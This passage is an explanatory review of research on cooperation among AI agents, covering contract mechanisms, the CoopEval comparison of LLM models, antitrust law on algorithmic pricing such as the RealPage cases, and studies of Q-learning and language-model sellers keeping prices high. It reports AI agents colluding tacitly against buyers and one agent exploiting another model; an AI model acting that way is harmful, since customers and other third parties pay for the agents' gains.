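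Piche and colleagues also told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. This worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games, where the agent has to judge whether an offer or message counts as defection.

### How a contract removes the gain from defecting

Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays that cooperator 3. The payoffs become:

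| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Any payment above 2 would work, because without the contract a player gained 2 by defecting against a cooperator and only 1 by defecting against a defector. If both cooperate, neither pays, and each gets the COCO value of 3.

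The players must still agree to sign a contract. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that side payments don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each player commits to them unilaterally. Later work therefore often requires all players to accept a contract before it takes effect.

In earlier work, published in 2024, Andreas Haupt and others had reinforcement-learning agents bargain over one adjustable term in a fixed type of contract. Tewolde and colleagues note that some forms of contract can rule out inefficient equilibria but may divide the gains very unequally.

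Agents can also learn to reward each other without a contract. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such methods. In "gifting", agents have an extra action that rewards others. In LIO ("Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents"), each agent learns what rewards to offer. In MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. The paper shows that LIO can lose cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when all the payoffs change scale, although the dilemma remains the same.

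Their own method, DRIVE, avoids this by using differences between the agents' rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average reward, and the difference adjusts both agents' rewards. If a defector gets 5 and its partner's current reward and recent average are both 0, the adjustment swaps their payoffs, so the defector no longer benefits from defecting. But a defector that refused to take part would keep its 5, so someone must enforce the protocol.

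### Comparing four mechanisms

CoopEval compares contracts with three other ways of supporting cooperation. Besides Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, the models were GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. They played every combination of models three times in most conditions. The mechanisms were:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 and see the last three rounds.
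- **Reputation.** Players change partners each round and see the new partner's recent actions. In a longer version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator act for them. A good mediator cooperates for everyone if all delegate, and otherwise defects for those who did.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their actions.

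For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, the players voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a small traveller's dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot, which grows by half before they divide it equally. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

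In the table below, 0% is the average payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the average when everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| **Reputation, longer version** | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
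| **Reputation** | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| **Mediation** | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| **Contracts** | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts had the highest average mainly because of the public goods game. They did about as well as mediation in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did best in the trust game.

Theory does not predict these differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that players are patient enough under repetition and the record is detailed enough under reputation. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium. With contracts, one good proposal was often enough to produce cooperation, because the players usually accepted it, and cooperating was then clearly the best action.

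The poor results for reputation are harder to explain. Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma with reputation, they also cooperated more when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what theory predicts. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in smaller open-weight models. People cooperated more with a fixed partner than with changing ones, but the models on average cooperated somewhat less with a fixed partner.

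Contracts also left some signatories worse off. Across all four games, Claude averaged 56% on the scale above, while Gemini without reasoning averaged 114%. In the public goods game, Claude's average payoff was 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected, though its results varied greatly between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" when contracts are available.

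They then simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. Without a mechanism, the average fell to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 99%. This is encouraging, but the simulation changed only how common each model was. Tewolde and colleagues leave models trained specifically for these games to future work. Such models might learn to exploit a mechanism, as Piche and colleagues' agent exploited GPT-OSS-120B.

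### Contracts in a more complicated game

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested a game in which a contract often doesn't cover every possible outcome, though it can in simpler games. Two agents cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. They often need each other's chips and can promise to give up chips for each other's later steps, but without a contract either can break that promise.

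Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each played copies of themselves. Without contracts, they earned 77% of the highest joint score. When they negotiated a contract that a program then enforced, they earned 89%.

The form of the contract mattered most when neither agent could finish alone. Both agents finished in 61% of these games without a contract and in 79% with a contract enforced by a program. When another language model enforced the agreement by rereading the negotiation, both finished in 46%. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few for both agents to finish. But agents with an ordinary-language contract made fewer of the trades they still needed, often because they thought the contract was enough.

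When only one agent could finish alone, contracts enforced by a program raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% without significantly changing the stronger one's. Both could have gained, but the stronger agents rarely used their better bargaining position.

### From textbook games to deployment

A model's cooperation rate in one experiment is a poor guide to its rate in another. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), with no manager or communication, a Claude model always cooperated and a Gemini model did so 96% of the time. In CoopEval, the Claude and Gemini models nearly always defected when no mechanism was available. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found no model within the human range of 20–50% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but Affonso found several within that range, including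 GPT-5.4 at 48%.

Cooperation in one kind of game also does not predict behaviour in another. Affonso found that models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when bargaining. Hiding the game's name helps prevent a model from reciting a familiar answer, but the model may still recognise the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is common in training data.

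Deployed agents also rarely choose between two labelled actions. They can agree to a limit and then ignore it, or report their position honestly and still demand everything. A test for a procurement agent, for example, should use the same model version, instructions and tools as the real system, and include partners that try to exploit the agent. Developers would need to repeat the test after each update.

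CoopEval's comparisons between mechanisms are probably more useful than its absolute cooperation rates, because the models and basic instructions stayed the same while the rules changed. But its score counts only the players' own payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues warn that mechanisms like these could also help agents collude at other people's expense.

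## When is cooperation between agents collusion?

Agents that cooperate with each other can harm people who are not players in the game. The standard example is pricing, where much of what sellers gain by not competing comes from their customers.

### Two sellers and their buyers

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price, with these profits:

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
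|---|---|---|
| **Price high** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **Price low** | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which pricing high counts as cooperating. In a single round, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to price low. If the sellers meet repeatedly, grim trigger can keep both prices high when the discount factor is at least (14 − 10)/(14 − 6) = 1/2. The COCO value is 10 for each seller with no payment between them, so an arbitrator who followed it would recommend that both price high, as a cartel would.

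Now include the buyers' surplus, which is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay:

| Prices | Sellers | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both high** | 10, 10 | 0 | 20 |
| **One high, one low** | 2, 14 | 6 | 22 |
| **Both low** | 6, 6 | 12 | 24 |

The efficient outcome is now for both sellers to price low, because when they move from low to high prices, they gain 8 in total but the buyers lose 12.

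The Harsanyi–Shapley value shows how the three would divide the 24 if the buyers were a player with no actions of their own. For each group, v is the largest margin by which it can make its own total exceed everyone else's:

| Group | v | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| **One seller alone** | −12 | Both low |
| **Buyers alone** | −20 | Both high |
| **Both sellers** | 20 | Both high |
| **One seller and the buyers** | 12 | Both low |
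| **Everyone** | 24 | Both low |

Averaging as Chen and colleagues do, each seller gets (−12 + 16 + 24)/3 = 28/3, or about 9.33, and the buyers get (−20 + 12 + 24)/3 = 16/3, or about 5.33. The buyers pay the sellers a total of 6.67 to price low, though under ordinary competition they would have had the same low prices and kept all 12. They pay because the sellers' power to price high together increases the sellers' share under the formula, just as a player's ability to harm the other increased that player's share under the COCO value. If high prices were impossible, the formula would give the sellers 6 each and the buyers 12.

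The sellers might not even accept this division, because it gives them 18.67 together and a cartel would give them 20. The formula gives them less because it also counts what each seller could do by siding with the buyers against the other seller.

Adding the buyers therefore changes which outcome is efficient, but it doesn't protect them if the way the gains are divided rewards threats and they can't make any. Leaving them out is worse, because training copies of an agent on their average payoff, as Lee and colleagues did with DUOS, would then reward a cartel in this market. A payoff table that lists only the sellers also can't show whether their restraint hurts anyone. For example, two fishing fleets that limit their catch may be preserving the stock, raising the price of fish, or both.

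### High prices and collusion

Economists disagree about whether high prices alone amount to collusion. Joseph Harrington's 2018 definition requires a reward-punishment scheme, in which firms reward each other for keeping prices above the competitive level and punish any firm that departs from those prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) contrasts this with the argument by Ibrahim Abada and others that consumers are harmed by the prices, "not the policy functions that produce those prices". Abada's group defines algorithmic collusion as persistently supracompetitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce without being designed to.

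The two definitions agree if both sellers in the example use grim trigger, because the threat of punishment keeps prices high.

Suppose instead that two agents happened to try low prices only in the same rounds. Each has learned that a low price earns 6 and a high price earns 10, so both charge the high price. Either could earn 14 by undercutting alone, but neither has learned this, and neither has a plan to punish the other. This is not collusion under Harrington's definition, but it is under the other definition if it persists. The buyers lose 12 in either case.

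The second definition is more useful for judging how much harm an algorithm does, but it is hard to apply outside a simulation because the competitive price is rarely known. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, point out that sellers of differentiated products charge more than their marginal cost even in a one-round equilibrium, and that researchers studying real markets usually lack the cost and demand data needed to calculate that equilibrium. Harrington's definition requires knowing how a seller would respond to a price cut that may never occur. An investigator can find this out more easily for a program than for a manager, by feeding the program a hypothetical cut.

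Collusion can be explicit or tacit, depending on whether the sellers agreed on anything. In explicit collusion, firms deal with each other directly and agree on prices or output. In tacit collusion, according to an OECD description that Bichler and colleagues quote, each firm independently chooses its own most profitable strategy, but recognises that the firms' results depend on each other. Two sellers could play grim trigger with the same prices and punishment in either case, but whether they agreed to do so is usually decisive in competition law.

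### Why the law looks for an agreement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but not "conscious parallelism", in which firms knowingly follow each other's prices without agreeing to. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) cites a US appeals court's explanation in the 1988 case Clamp-All. The court did not consider such pricing desirable, but thought it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for it. A court can order two sellers to stop discussing prices, but it can't sensibly order them to ignore each other's prices, because competing sellers have to watch those too. If the court set a price itself, it would be acting as a price regulator.

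Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition without a formal agreement. In its 1975 sugar cartel judgment, the Court of Justice held that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are expected to do, but may not make direct or indirect contact to influence each other's conduct.

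That contact can go through software. In the Eturas case (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message about capping their online discounts at 3%, and the system then applied the cap. The Court of Justice held that a national court could presume an agency had taken part in a concerted practice if it knew of the message, unless it distanced itself from the practice or had other evidence to the contrary.

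Tacit collusion without such contact is therefore generally lawful under both systems' rules on agreements, however high the price. An agreement on prices is still unlawful if people use software to carry it out. Bichler and colleagues mention a British case in which a cartel of online poster sellers used simple pricing algorithms to coordinate their prices on Amazon.

### When competitors share pricing software

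It is less obvious whether competitors have agreed on anything when each separately buys the same pricing software. The main US case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends apartment rents. The Justice Department sued it in 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two kinds of alleged agreement. In the first, landlords agreed to share confidential data, which RealPage used to recommend rents to their competitors. In the second, each landlord agreed with RealPage to use software that both knew was designed to align competitors' prices. On this theory, the landlords need not have discussed rents with each other, since each one's contract with RealPage is already an agreement.

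The proposed settlement restricts the data and some features of the software:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may use only the property owner's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- RealPage may not stop landlords from overriding a recommendation.
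- Any limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must set them individually.

RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing under this settlement, Newsday reported. A judge must approve the settlement, and the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the landlord Willow Bridge, filed in July, still treated that approval as pending. Renters' private lawsuits ended separately in settlements worth nearly $360 million, which a federal court approved, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

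One critic quoted by Common Dreams called the government's settlement a sham because "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The critic is right about the economics, because grim trigger in the sellers' example needs only the rival's posted price, which any customer can see. But confidential data can make coordination easier by revealing discounts and vacancies that posted prices don't show.

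US courts have also focused on confidential data. In July 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino-hotels that used a common pricing tool. The plaintiffs alleged that the hotels gave a vendor current, confidential data, received recommendations based on it and usually followed them. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), this was the first time a federal appeals court had let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss, and the Ninth Circuit had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels less than a year earlier. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that the Third Circuit did not find the software unlawful or decide how it worked. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that a claim can go forward if, but only if, plaintiffs can allege that the vendor pooled competitors' confidential information to make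 its recommendations.

Two states have passed their own laws. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all markets. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. The data need not be confidential. But using such an algorithm is illegal only if it is part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another person into adopting the algorithm's recommendation.

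Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that AB 325 may prohibit little that wasn't already illegal. The law's change to court procedure may matter more. Plaintiffs in any case under California's main antitrust law now need only allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible. They don't have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, which is hard to do before they have seen the defendant's software.

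New York's law covers only rental housing but goes further. The New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025) defines a "coordinating function" as collecting prices, supply levels or lease dates from at least two separate owners or managers, processing them and recommending rents or other terms. The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on recommendations from software that does this as having made an unlawful agreement. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that landlords agreed with each other, and the text makes no exception for public data. The law took effect in December 2025. RealPage has challenged it as a violation of free speech, and the two sides were still contesting the case in February 2026, according to Law360's *RealPage, Inc. v. James*.

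### When agents learn separately

Suppose each seller in the example trains its own agent, nobody communicates, and both agents learn grim trigger at the high price. The buyers lose as much as they would to a cartel, but there is no agreement for a court to find under Section 1.

The newer rules don't clearly fill this gap. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* explains that AB 325 does not apply to firms that use their proprietary tools. If both sellers license the same learning software and it reads competitors' prices, the software seems to meet the definition of a common pricing algorithm, but a plaintiff would still have to prove conspiracy or coercion. The RealPage settlement binds only RealPage and allows the use of public data.

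New York's law might apply to some separately trained agents. Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025) advises that tools using only one landlord's own data are generally safe. But an agent that gathers two competitors' advertised rents and recommends a rent to its owner could fit the law's wording, even if no other landlord uses it. An agent that observes only its own prices and profits would not fit it, though some such agents can also end up charging high prices.

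US federal guidance on collaboration between competitors may change. The agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them, according to the American Action Forum. The Justice Department listed algorithmic pricing among the possible topics.

According to Carissimo and colleagues, Harrington proposes banning algorithms that base prices on competitors' past prices. This would partly answer the objection in Clamp-All, because a court can order a company to remove an input from a program. But it would stop a seller from automatically matching a competitor's discount, and it would miss agents that reach high prices without observing their competitors. Carissimo and colleagues consider the ban unrealistic and not necessarily good for consumers.

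Carissimo and colleagues would instead ask whether the developers chose their algorithms' settings competitively. They simulated two sellers using Q-learning, whose developers each chose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor, with ten possible values for each setting. They ran each of the million combinations for 40,000 rounds and counted the profits earned during learning. Each developer's choice was the best reply to the other's in only one combination, where prices were only slightly above the competitive level. Highly collusive prices required settings that at least one developer could have profitably changed. The researchers conclude that such prices result from developers choosing settings together, which they call "algorithm orchestration" and consider explicit collusion.

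The simulation shows that high prices can depend on choices people make before the agents start interacting, so an investigator has good reason to ask how those choices were made. But settings that are not best replies don't prove an agreement. Two firms might copy the same published defaults, or never test whether other settings would earn more. The argument for collusion is stronger when a single platform or vendor chooses the settings for competing sellers, because it can tune their algorithms for joint profit without the sellers communicating.

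## Do reinforcement-learning pricing agents learn to punish price cuts?

Q-learning agents that set prices in simulated markets usually end up charging well above the competitive price. Many researchers have reproduced this result, but they disagree about what keeps the prices high. Each agent may have learned that its rival will retaliate against a price cut, or neither may have discovered that undercutting would be profitable. Only the first explanation would make this collusion in Harrington's sense, which requires a reward-punishment scheme. The two explanations call for different remedies.

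### The standard experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set up the simulated market that many later studies use. Two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit, choose prices at the same time in every period. Their products are similar but not identical, and customers can also buy nothing. At prices p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

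q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and earns a profit of (p₁ − 1)q₁. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium is for both sellers to charge about 1.473, the competitive price. Their joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.925, the monopoly price. The formula gives these profits:

| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Both competitive** | 0.22 | 0.22 |
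| **Both monopoly** | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| **Seller 1 undercuts at 1.66, seller 2 at the monopoly price** | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Grim trigger could sustain the monopoly price at any discount factor above about 0.4, and the agents' discount factor is 0.95.

Each agent chooses from 15 evenly spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. Its state is the pair of prices the two sellers set in the previous period, which gives 225 possible states and a table of 3,375 Q values. It picks prices at random at first, and its exploration then declines towards zero. It never communicates with its rival and starts with no information about demand.

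Researchers measure the outcome with an index that is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues calculate it from profits, while some later studies use prices. The two can differ a lot. For example, if both sellers charge 1.775, the price index is 0.67 but the profit index is about 0.86, because profits change little as the price approaches the monopoly level.

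### What happens after a forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of many combinations of learning and exploration settings. The average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

The index also fell, to 0.76, when one seller's costs were half the other's. Total profit would have been highest if the low-cost seller had sold more and the other less, but the low-cost seller could not compensate the other with a side payment. The agents instead settled on prices that gave the high-cost seller a disproportionate share of the gain.

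To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues made one agent cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most against its rival's current price. They then let both agents follow their learned policies again. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and in most cases both agents were back at their old prices after five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first agent's total discounted profit in more than 95% of cases.

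They had two further reasons for calling this response punishment. First, after a small forced cut, both prices fell further in the next period, which they argue would be odd if prices were simply returning to a resting point. Second, prices were close to competitive when punishment could not deter price cuts, because the agents had no memory or heavily discounted future profits. At a discount factor of 0.35, for example, the profit index was only 0.16.

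In about half the simulations, both agents ended up playing best replies to each other in the states they reached. Calvano and colleagues concluded that once learning is over, there is "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms", however clever the opponent.

### High prices without punishment

In other simulations, agents that cannot punish each other still charge high prices. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, attribute this to correlated errors. Like the Q-learners without memory described earlier, agents that happen to raise their prices together may keep them high because they are slow to learn how much either could earn by undercutting the other. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, and it does not require either agent to monitor the other.

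If this is the cause, prices should fall when agents also learn from the prices they did not charge. Suppose that after every round in the two-price market of the previous section, each agent calculates what its other price would have earned against the rival's actual price. A low price earns 14 instead of 10 against a high-priced rival, and 6 instead of 2 against a low-priced one, so agents that consider only the current round learn to charge it. Chica and colleagues cite experiments by John Asker and others in which this kind of updating led to competitive prices, while ordinary updating could sustain prices close to the monopoly level.

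More exploration can have the same effect. Bichler and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim Abada and others in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude.

Bichler and colleagues tested several bandit algorithms, which track how much each price has earned and ignore what rivals charged. Most reached the competitive price, but the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm did not. It adds a bonus to the average profit of prices it has rarely tried, then picks the price with the highest total. UCB makes no random choices, so identical copies can test the same prices in the same periods. Prices became competitive quickly when one seller used a different algorithm, and they were much lower with more than three sellers.

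### An audit of 1,024 pairs

These results show that high prices don't require punishment, but they don't show whether the agents in the original experiment had learned to punish. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) examined this by training 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market for two million periods each, then switching learning off and testing the finished policies. The average price index was 0.668.

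The forced price cut had the effect that Calvano and colleagues reported. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs later returned to their old prices or cycle of prices. On average, the agent that made the cut gained 0.035 at first and lost 0.208 afterwards. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs (92%).

However, the rival reacted the same way when its partner raised its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival lowered its own price, typically from about 1.78 to 1.51, and prices then recovered. Epivent and Lambin had found this pattern earlier. A strategy that punishes every departure from the agreed price can still be an equilibrium, but a cartel would have little reason to punish a member for charging more. The result also weakens the argument based on small price cuts, because prices seem to pass through low levels as they recover from any disturbance.

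In 914 pairs, the two policies led to the same final prices, or the same cycle, from all 225 states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider this the pivotal finding, because prices in these pairs would recover from any disturbance. That seems too strong, since two win-stay, lose-shift players also return to mutual cooperation from every possible outcome, yet with suitable payoffs their brief punishment deters defection. The important question is therefore whether an agent could gain by deviating.

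Their calculation of the best possible deviation is more convincing. They held each partner's policy fixed and found the plan that would earn an agent the most. The plan could include repeated price cuts and take the partner's reactions into account. It raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best reply, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

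This can be reconciled with the earlier finding that half the simulations reached equilibrium. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the original method, it checked whether an agent could gain by changing one price and then returning to its learned policy. A plan that changes several prices can raise profit even when no single change does.

They also paired each agent with agents from other training runs, and the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. When Calvano and colleagues ran a similar test and let the agents keep learning, the profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. These drops are weak evidence about punishment, because an equilibrium strategy only has to be a best reply to the partner it faces. But they suggest that replacing one seller's agent could disrupt high prices for a while.

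Most agents also failed to respond sensibly to a real threat. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired them with a grim trigger player that began by cooperating, 77% undercut it within four periods and never regained its cooperation. The same 225-state table can represent both grim trigger and a more forgiving punishment, so the policy format does not explain these results.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that prices are high and that consumers are worse off. They also accept the equilibrium statistics that Calvano and colleagues reported, and agree that the rival's reaction makes a one-period price cut unprofitable. But they argue that this reaction does not deter the most profitable deviations. On their account, prices stay high because the agents have stopped exploring and never try those deviations.

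The size of the possible gain from deviating is less certain, because the main experiment stopped training after a fixed time, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained until the policies stopped changing. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs using Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the best deviation gained 10.4% on average. Five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely, but it was still substantial.

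Therefore, when an investigator feeds a seller's program a hypothetical price cut, a lower price in response does not prove that the program is punishing the cut. The investigator should also test price rises and longer deviations.

### Faster learning algorithms

The audit covers only tabular Q-learners. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tests soft actor-critic agents, which use neural networks, can choose any price within a range, and learn much faster. If sellers changed prices every hour, Q-learners would need about a century to converge, while Frick's agents trained for 50,000 periods, or about six years. After this training, the average profit index was about 0.30, and individual runs ranged from 0.1 to 0.6.

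Frick also forced one-period price cuts, and 36% of them were unprofitable. In those cases, the rival typically cut its price for one period, and both prices then gradually recovered. In one run that Frick examined in detail, a small cut had no lasting effect, but a larger one moved both agents permanently to a price near the competitive level. Because the outcome depended on the size of the cut, this run looks more like deliberate punishment than the behaviour of most pairs in the audit does.

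The 36% figure is weaker evidence of punishment than it appears. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of the cuts were unprofitable. Undercutting a low price gains little, so a cut can be unprofitable even if nobody punishes it. Frick found that 83% of the unprofitable cuts remained unprofitable when repeated for five periods, but did not calculate the best possible deviation. The profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent.

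With PPO, the policy-gradient method mentioned earlier, agents instead charged high prices whatever their rivals did. They reached a profit index above 0.8 in about 5,000 periods.

Whether agents punish price cuts matters for proposed remedies. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) assumes that whenever Q-learners reach a collusive outcome, their policies contain a punishment for each seller that deviates. It therefore aims to detect and remove the punishments rather than act on prices directly. This approach would have nothing to remove if agents charged high prices unconditionally.

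### When high prices lock in

Chica and colleagues prove how this can happen to Q-learners with separate tables. Their agents explore for a fixed time and then always choose the price with the highest estimated value. A high price lasts for ever if two conditions hold when exploration ends:

- Every agent ranks the high price first, both in the current state and in the state that follows when everyone charges it.
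- In the latter state, no other price has an estimated value above that of earning the high-price profit for ever.

In the two-price market with a discount factor of 0.9, earning 10 per period forever is worth 100. If the rival charged the high price unconditionally, undercutting it forever would be worth 140. But an agent that estimates the value of undercutting at only 50 and ranks the high price first will never undercut, so it will never correct its estimate.

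To show that learning can produce these conditions, Chica and colleagues start with every estimate at zero. If all the agents happen to choose the high price throughout the exploration phase, their estimates for undercutting stay at zero and the high price locks in. The same argument applies to the competitive price. The proof gives only a tiny lower bound on the probability of lock-in, at most 1 in 50,625 for two sellers and 15 prices. Because the proof covers just one of the many ways prices could lock in, this bound is a poor guide to how often they do.

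The learned tables can also contain grim trigger, which, unlike unconditional high pricing, can be an equilibrium in a market where undercutting is profitable. The two strategies still look identical in market data, because after exploration ends no agent undercuts and so none is punished.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that estimate demand from their own prices and sales while ignoring their rivals' prices. Suppose each seller's demand is 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's price, plus random noise. If the two prices always rise and fall together, a price increase of 1 appears to reduce demand by only 0.6. Each seller then charges 2.5/1.2, or about 2.08, the price that maximises their joint revenue. If the sellers vary their prices independently, each learns the true effect of its own price and ends up charging the competitive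 price of 2.5/1.6, or about 1.56.

This is why exploration matters in their results. If exploration fades too quickly, prices can settle at many levels, some competitive and some nearly collusive. Enough continued exploration makes prices competitive, but it permanently costs sellers some revenue.

Bichler and colleagues prove that, in several standard models of price competition, prices also become competitive, or nearly so, when sellers use "mean-based" algorithms, which almost never choose a price once its average profit is clearly below another's. The algorithms first abandon prices that are never a best reply to anything their rivals might charge. With those prices gone, other prices stop being best replies, so the algorithms abandon them too. This repeats until only the Nash price or its neighbours on the price grid remain.

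Firms also choose which algorithm to use, and studies disagree about whether this protects customers. In Conjeaud's model, firms that choose only their exploration rates still earn more than the competitive profit. Carissimo and colleagues let firms choose three settings and found prices only slightly above the competitive level. In Wu and Zeevi's model, a seller always does better by including its rivals' prices in its demand estimates, and prices become competitive once every seller does so. Whether customers are protected therefore depends on which algorithms and settings firms can choose from, and a firm that could use a better demand model might not stay with a simple Q-learner.

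### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field study, by Stephanie Assad and others, examined German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Frick reports that average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted the software, but did not change significantly when a station adopted it alone. According to Chica and colleagues, adoption raised margins only in markets with more than one station.

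This is good evidence that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand or respond to costs, stations without competitors should have benefited too.

The study cannot show how the software did this, because the researchers could not observe it learning. Margins rose gradually over about two years, as one would expect if agents were learning to keep prices high. But Frick notes that human sellers took about as long to coordinate in an earlier study of petrol prices. With hourly price changes, two years is about 17,500 periods, far fewer than the Q-learners or Frick's soft actor-critic agents needed.

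The software may not have been learning. Chica and colleagues cite theoretical work by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay in which simple pricing rules lead to higher prices without explicit coordination. Margins alone also do not show whether competing stations used the same vendor's software, or whether any of the software would have punished a price cut.

Conjeaud mentions a study by Musolff that found a similar effect among sellers on Amazon, but Wu and Zeevi describe the empirical evidence as sparse. Bichler and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms priced about a third of 1,600 best-selling Amazon products in 2015, but they know of no evidence that Q-learning, the algorithm most of the simulations study, is widely used for pricing.

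## Do language-model pricing agents keep prices high?

In many simulated markets, language-model sellers settle on prices well above the competitive level, even though they cannot communicate and nobody has told them to collude. How far above depends on the model, the wording of its instructions, the information it receives and the rivals it faces. A language model has already learned about markets in training and can settle on a price within a few dozen periods, whereas a Q-learner starts with no such knowledge and may need a million.

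### The first experiments

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. With two sellers, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each agent received its cost per unit, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits. It wrote its reasoning, plans and insights, then chose a price. It received the plans and insights again in the next period. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a computer program.

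Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies. The profit prompt also told the agent not to do anything that undermines profitability. The undercutting prompt instead allowed risky or aggressive experiments and stated that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

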